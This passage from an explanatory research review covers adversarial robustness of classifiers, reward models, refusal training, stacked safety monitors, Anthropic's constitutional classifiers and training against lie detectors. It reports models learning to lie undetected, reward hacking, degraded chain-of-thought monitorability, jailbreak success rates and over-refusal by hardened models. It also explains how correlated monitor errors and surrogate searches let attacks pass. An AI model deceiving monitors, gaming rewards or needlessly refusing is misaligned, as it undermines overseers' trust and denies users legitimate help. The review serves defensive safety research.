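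Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version, in which the robust classifier has better worst-case alignment over all positions of μ. They also show that the loss of accuracy is avoidable on some data, where ordinary training picks a fragile classifier but adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

If a robust classifier's gradient points towards the other class, following it should add real features of that class to a picture. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this on photographs in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They started from a random image and altered it by gradient descent until an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave a chosen class a high score. The results were recognisable pictures of the class, although the classifier was not trained to generate images and was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based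 Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes that the same procedure makes imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary classifier.

The pictures were less realistic than their Inception Score suggests. That score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, and theirs was 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they match better, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between models, so a second classifier is likely to be confident about them too. Optimising against even a robust classifier therefore raised another classifier's confidence more than it improved realism.

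The method also can't add features the classifier hasn't learned. It failed with one robust classifier for horses and zebras, apparently because that classifier relied on backgrounds rather than the animals.

### Attacking a reward model to repair it

Similarly, optimising against a robust reward model should yield good answers. Ordinary reward models fail this test, since Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. Bukharin and colleagues searched for bad answers with high scores, partly to train reward models to reject them. Each round of their method has five steps.

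1. Take a target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, with their scores rescaled to be comparable.
2. Train a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise R₁ − λR₂, with λ usually above 1. An answer earns this reward only if R₁ scores it above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.
3. Keep the answers for which this difference is unusually large, at more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.
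4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that R₁ rates above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

No person checks the new labels, so the method depends on disagreement between R₁ and R₂ indicating poor quality. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the score from a gold model. Among the answers that the attack produced, the correlation was −0.70, so the labels are probably right for these extreme cases.

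After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In the experiment with a gold model, the policies' peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying or preventing the later decline. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 83.29% to 83.99%. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

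The search looks for disagreement between reward models, so it mostly finds errors specific to one of them. The longer period of improvement therefore suggests that such errors cause a good part of ordinary overoptimisation. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors all the reward models share, so it can't replace human judgement about those.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests that different exploits have something in common. In its setup, a policy learns to exploit a fixed reward model while an "auditor" learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. A policy that had learned only to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, and an auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped to suppress others. But the auditor is much like a probe, so a policy might learn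 to evade it.

### Telling a reward model what should not matter

Developers can also specify harmless changes directly. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. In RewardBench's maths questions, every right answer happens to be in a box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Changing the format could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

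To make a reward model less sensitive to such changes, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training answer y as ỹ and added a penalty to the loss:

α · ( R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ) )²

The 28 changes reduced accuracy on chat questions by an average of 15.3 points without the penalty and 7.9 points with it. The benefit extended to changes not in the training data. Accuracy on the original chat questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but some of that drop may have come from quirks of the benchmark. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, either as the final output or for further training, a language model judge preferred the more robust model's results in up to 59% of cases.

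Paraphrases gave much less protection against an attacker who searched for edits that worked. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) gave an attacker up to 512 steps to edit a rejected answer so that it outscored the preferred one. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred answers and counted any rise in the score as a success. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against reward models with different training.

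| Changes used in training | Typing errors and word swaps | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Small shifts in the token vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Typing errors and word swaps | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
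| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Each method helped most, or nearly most, against the kind of changes used in its training. Plausible word swaps almost always succeeded eventually, although the combined training raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83. Some of these successes may not be errors by the reward model, because dozens of sensible word changes could turn a rejected answer into a good one that deserves a higher score.

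Tamber and colleagues then trained policies based on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model judge preferred answers from policies trained with the more robust reward models in about 46% of comparisons and answers from policies trained with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The policies trained with the more robust models also stayed closer to their starting point. The reward model given the strongest robustness training fit held-out preferences less well than the ordinary one, but its policies still did better. Robustness therefore has some value that accuracy on a fixed test does not measure.

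These results support the parallel prediction, but the gains are small. The test is also easier than the one for images, because the policies already write well and a KL penalty keeps them near their starting point, whereas Santurkar and colleagues started from random images. A closer match to the image test would be to repeat Zhang and colleagues' search against a robust reward model and check whether the highest-scoring text becomes readable.

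### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid listing harmless changes. They assume only that the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy encounters, which is close to the 2019 definition of a useful feature. They then consider every reward function that fits this assumption and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. Let R be the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. The problem becomes to maximise

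r · E[R] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − E[R]² )

where E[R] is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's.

If this expression is positive, the new policy must do better than the reference policy on the true reward. Rearranging shows that this happens when

E[R] / √χ² > √(1 − r²)

The left side divides the gain in proxy reward by the largest gain possible for a change in behaviour of that size, so it can't exceed 1. A policy has to achieve 44% of the largest possible gain when r = 0.9, and 92% when r = 0.4. With a weak proxy, the guarantee therefore covers only changes in behaviour that go almost entirely into raising the proxy, because any other change might reduce the true reward. The guarantee also requires the policy to stay within situations that the reference policy encounters, since elsewhere the true reward could be anything.

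Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulations, including traffic control, glucose monitoring and a small language-model task. Because it optimises the worst case, it unsurprisingly had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalises changes in behaviour in a similar way. It was competitive with that method on the true reward. In the language task, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

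Developers also have to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each simulation and settled on values between 0.3 and 0.9, but they say no principled method exists. Considering every possible reward can also make a policy too cautious, so they offer a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the list. It also requires people to decide which features matter, much as they have to choose the perturbation set for images.

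### Training chat models to refuse under attack

To make refusal more robust, developers train a chat model to refuse altered versions of harmful requests. They also train it on ordinary tasks to preserve its other abilities. Finding adversarial suffixes during training is slow, and one method that does this took over 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another method takes less compute because it shifts the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens as they enter the network. But most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real text.

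*MixAT* (2025) rewrites harmful requests as persuasive paraphrases, then shifts the paraphrases' embeddings. The table shows attack success rates for versions of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. The last column is the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals using harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Attacks used in training | Persuasive paraphrases | Repeated rewriting by another model | Suffixes | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest score |
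|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Shifted embeddings | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT and suffixes | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on suffixes stopped suffix attacks but left most paraphrase attacks working, while training on paraphrases stopped those but left most suffix attacks working. MixAT protected against a much broader range of attacks, reducing the success rate of suffixes from 85.0% to 12.5% and of human-written jailbreaks from 100% to 5.0%, although it trained on neither. The figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of only about 40 requests, so small differences between the methods are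 unreliable.

MixAT also makes models refuse many more harmless requests. It lowered the XSTest score from 98.8% to 74.0% on Zephyr and from 98.0% to 40.0% on Llama 3 8B. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed (from 56.2% to 55.8%), so developers who checked only general ability would miss the extra refusals. Shifted embeddings may contribute to them, since a large enough shift could make a harmful request resemble a harmless one, and training on paraphrases alone had little effect on XSTest. But they can't be the only cause, because the model trained on real suffixes had the lowest score.

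Adversarially trained models can still comply when a user translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the language people use. They distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit one model's quirks, from data-specific prompts, which would likely be followed by a harmful answer in natural text and so tend to transfer to other models. This resembles the distinction between model-specific flaws and features of the data.

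Hu and colleagues find data-specific prompts by starting from harmful answers. For each answer, they write 1,000 possible prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in text before an answer as well as after it. They keep the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behaviour, 1,600 in total, and shift their embeddings during training. Prompts of this kind, aimed at Llama 3 8B, transferred to five other models much better than suffixes did. Hu and colleagues report that their method makes models considerably more robust than earlier methods that rely on a fixed dataset.

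They also prove that the average loss under attack differs between generated and real prompts by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average distance between the two distributions of prompts. The protection therefore depends on how well the diffusion model represents the ways people ask for harmful things.

It isn't clear that the past tense is a non-robust feature. The model may have learned to treat it, like a fictional frame, as a sign that it should answer, or its safety training may have contained too few harmful requests in the past tense. Adding such requests to the training could help in either case, by breaking the link between tense and harmlessness or by filling the gap. This is consistent with the 2019 account, which predicts only that more data of the same kind will not help.

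### Side effects on other kinds of robustness

Training a model to resist one set of changes may make it more sensitive to others. Tamber and colleagues trained a reranker, a model that sorts search results, to ignore unrelated sentences. The success rate of attacks with typing errors and word swaps rose slightly, from 94.2% to 96.2%.

A larger concern is that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them and then fail on a duck photographed on land. The small pixel changes usually used in adversarial training can't turn a lake into a forest, so the background can count as a robust feature. Training that discourages fragile features may then make the classifier rely more on the background.

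Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examine when training on attacked data makes a classifier rely more on a spurious feature. Their simple setting has one spurious feature and one that always matches the label. They train a linear classifier, attack its training data, and train a second classifier on the result. If the spurious feature separates the classes more easily than the other feature, the second classifier can rely on it more than the first did. But when the spurious feature matches the label only moderately often, attacks that shift every input value by the same amount can reduce this reliance. When it matches almost always, these attacks reduce reliance only if the other feature is easy to learn. The experiments use artificial data, so they don't show how large either effect is in practice.

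Training an activation probe on prompts with typing errors made it much better at detecting attacks that contained them, but the probe's largest failures were on new datasets. Typing errors leave a prompt's general layout intact, so this training could even encourage a probe to rely on layout.

### How well people can specify the harmless changes

For probes, small changes such as typos or added blocks of harmless code are easy to specify, so developers can create altered prompts automatically and reuse the original labels. Training a probe also takes little compute because the language model's weights stay fixed. But altering existing prompts may not cover prompts from a new source, since those are not variations of the existing ones.

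Developers can easily include suffixes in refusal training, but readable jailbreaks may change the request itself. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining safety as never producing harmful content, whatever the prompt. Developers still have to decide which answers are harmful. The training data must also include enough harmless requests that look harmful, or the model may learn to refuse those too.

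Reward models are the hardest case because a policy can change any part of an answer, and many of its changes are improvements that deserve a higher score. Even a change that developers know reward models overrate, such as extra length, can be useful in some answers. An extra paragraph may be padding, or it may contain the explanation the user needed.

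## What follows for oversight that relies on learned classifiers

Training can make a classifier harder to fool, but some errors always remain. How much harm they do depends on where the inputs come from. In ordinary use, people aren't trying to fool the classifier, but an attacker tries many versions of a request and keeps one that passes. When developers use the classifier's score as a training reward, the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including outputs the classifier scores highly by mistake.

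### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests in ordinary use, and every rewording of a request has the same independent 0.1% chance of passing. An attacker who tries 1,000 rewordings of one request has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A training run that samples 500,000 bad answers would get about 500 of them past the classifier even if the model learned nothing, and rewarding those answers makes similar ones more common. Real rewordings are not independent, so the true figures could be much better or worse, and the 99.9% catch rate isn't enough to tell which.

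In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much the figures can differ by sending 100 harmful requests to Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, in three forms: unaltered, with one fixed adversarial suffix, and with fluent text that an automated search had optimised against each safeguard. The table shows the share of requests that each of three safeguards blocked. The guard model is a separate language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful prompts and replies.

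| Safeguard | Unaltered | Fixed suffix | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Linear probe on a middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The probe performed almost as well as the guard model on unaltered requests, but it blocked none of the prompts that the search produced. These figures depend on the model and the attack. A probe of the same design on Llama 2 7B blocked 49% of the prompts found by search. Against the guard model, this search succeeded 3% of the time, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the budget succeeded 19% of the time.

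Optimising for a classifier's score can also expose differences between classifiers that ordinary tests miss. Eisenstein and colleagues found this when they compared reward models that were almost equally accurate.

### When two monitors miss the same case

Developers often add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each monitor misses 5% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%. If four fifths of each monitor's misses are cases that the other also misses, both miss 4%, so the second monitor catches only a fifth of what got past the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the joint miss rate,

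p₁·p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The 4% case corresponds to a ρ of 0.79. A ρ of only 0.28 gives 1.6%, about six times the independent figure.

Two monitors with unrelated flaws will rarely miss the same case, but an attack that reverses a fragile pattern can fool every monitor that relies on that pattern.

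Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and measured ρ for both the models' answers and linear probes on their activations. Two models' answers both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two probes set to accept as many claims overall. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the answers). Pairing probes from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, joint errors were slightly more common across families than within them.

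Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / ( 1 + (k − 1)·φ )

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

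*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two kinds of judge make correlated errors, and that using one to back up the other helps only a little. A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer.

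Pairing a model with a different kind of monitor may catch more than pairing it with another model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested monitors on 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected. No attacker took part, though, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases from outside their usual domain.

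Some cases are harder than others, so correlated errors don't prove that monitors share fragile features. Estimates of how much difficulty explains vary widely. In Kohli's main dataset, difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. In Yang's estimates, it explains between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and found that some requests were easier to get answered even with no safeguard. These differences between requests accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2. A learnability test on the cases that several monitors miss could help show whether the rest comes from shared patterns.

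Stacking monitors also adds false alarms, because any one of them can block a request. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, most of them set to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, while Vicuna without safeguards refused 8%. The full stack reduced successful attacks to 2%, but the guard model alone reduced them to 3%. Without the guard model, the other six let 57% of attacks succeed, while the rate calculated from their separate results was 47%. Testing safeguards one at a time therefore overstated the protection and understated the false alarms.

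### Classifiers that guard deployed models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of classifiers that guard a chat model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, here covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes example requests and answers for each item. The method then translates and paraphrases the examples or adds known jailbreaks, which amounts to choosing a perturbation set for text. Two classifiers are trained on this data. One checks the user's prompt, and the other rescores the reply after each token and can stop it partway through.

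Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in the domain. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the participants were attacking a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which was not part of this red-teaming, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

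*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, whose classifiers read each reply together with the request because a reply can look harmless alone. A linear probe on the guarded model's activations checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned language model. The system then combines the probe's score with the language model's.

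The probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The probe's training therefore averages its score over 16 tokens at a time and gives position t the weight

exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all positions s

where z_t is the averaged score at t. Positions that look harmless hardly count, so the probe isn't punished for passing a harmless opening. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

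The probe's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned classifier's scores than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' findings, because they paired probes with probes and answers with answers, while Anthropic's system uses one monitor of each kind.

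The table compares four generations of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
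| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear. The refusal rate, which caps the false-alarm rate, is also low. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on so few successful attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. The third system had also passed this test, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

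### Rewarding a model for passing a detector

A training algorithm can query a detector at every step, whereas red-teamers can submit only a limited number of prompts. Developers might still want to use a detector in training. A lie detector, for example, could catch false answers that human raters would reward.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether using a lie detector to label training data makes a model honest or teaches it to avoid detection. They built 65,000 examples, each with background information for the model, a user's question about it, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the information. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, then used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected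 lie 2, to represent raters who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2·(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third. A model that could not tell which lies would pass should therefore become honest with even a poor detector. In the experiment, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. Training had found the kinds of lie that pass, and for those the average detection rate is irrelevant.

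The outcome depended on three conditions:

- **Detection rate.** With detectors that caught more than about 90% of lies, reinforcement learning mostly produced honest models, apparently because the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common.
- **Distance from the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70%, a strong KL penalty brought lying close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed one odd template.
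- **Exploration.** A method called DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model never tries out its own answers on the reward. With realistic detectors, it kept lying below 25%.

The starting model had already learned to be honest, which probably helped, since a KL penalty preserves the starting model's behavior. A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. This is worrying because developers normally try to make reward models more accurate.

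*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a more encouraging result. It used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for retracting or correcting its own false claims. The complete system, in which probes also flag doubtful claims and choose the best of 32 corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. The trained model alone made 10% fewer false claims but about as many claims overall (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a language model with web search.

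During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model could raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its internal representation of the same text. After training, the probes still ranked corrections equally well on the trained model's own activations. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change the result. The same language model labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, so the evaluation could miss errors the probes learned from it.

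Even when a probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, training still rewards text that fools the probe. Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, and many of the models they trained still learned to lie.

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, name optimisation against a monitor as one cause. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards, so the damage can occur even if nobody trains against the monitor. The damage may be reversible. Anwar and Bakker took three models whose reasoning had become uninformative and restored most or all of the lost monitorability by training the reasoning to better predict the models' output.

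### Whether limits on the search are enough

The pessimistic view is that every learned overseer has errors and that enough optimisation will expose them. The overoptimisation curves for reward models support this view. Replacing the overseer may not help if its errors come from fragile patterns in the data.

An attacker's search has limits. In the latest Anthropic test, 198,000 queries produced one high-risk vulnerability, even though the attackers had free access, sample questions and the grading criteria. Searching also makes attackers easier to detect. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. That threshold is at least 100 times the refusal rate for ordinary traffic, so a provider could often spot and suspend such users before they succeeded.

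Limiting queries can make it harder to find a flaw specific to one classifier's weights, because an attacker usually has to query that classifier to find it. The limits help less when the error comes from a feature that similar classifiers share, because the attacker can search privately on a substitute and send only the finished prompt. The red-teaming results don't show how often this attack would work.

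Attackers also need a useful answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise can't check a model's instructions, and so needs reliable and detailed help with nearly every step of a complex process. Getting past a classifier can make that help harder to get. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one known jailbreak and 49% with another. The difference between the two suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less. The argument also applies only to harms that take many steps. An agent can delete a database with one command, so a classifier that misses once may fail to prevent the harm.

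During training, the developer controls the search and can limit it with a KL penalty, fewer steps or a fixed set of answers. Cundy and Gleave also recommend checking the result with a monitor not used in training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses this design, with one monitor to supply the reward and three others for evaluation. A held-out monitor helps less the more its errors correlate with those of the training monitor. If two monitors each miss 5% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.28, the second will miss about 32% of the cases the first misses. If developers keep retraining until a model passes the held-out monitor, they are optimising against that monitor too.

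Human checks are the remaining safeguard, but people can review only a few cases. If they review only those on which monitors disagree, they may miss many errors. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. They suggest an additional check that needs no human labels, in which both monitors are tested on a claim and its opposite. If both monitors accept both statements, they must share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' answers shared, depending on the dataset. It misses shared errors when both monitors accept the false statement and reject the true one, so people also need to review a random sample of the cases that every monitor approves.
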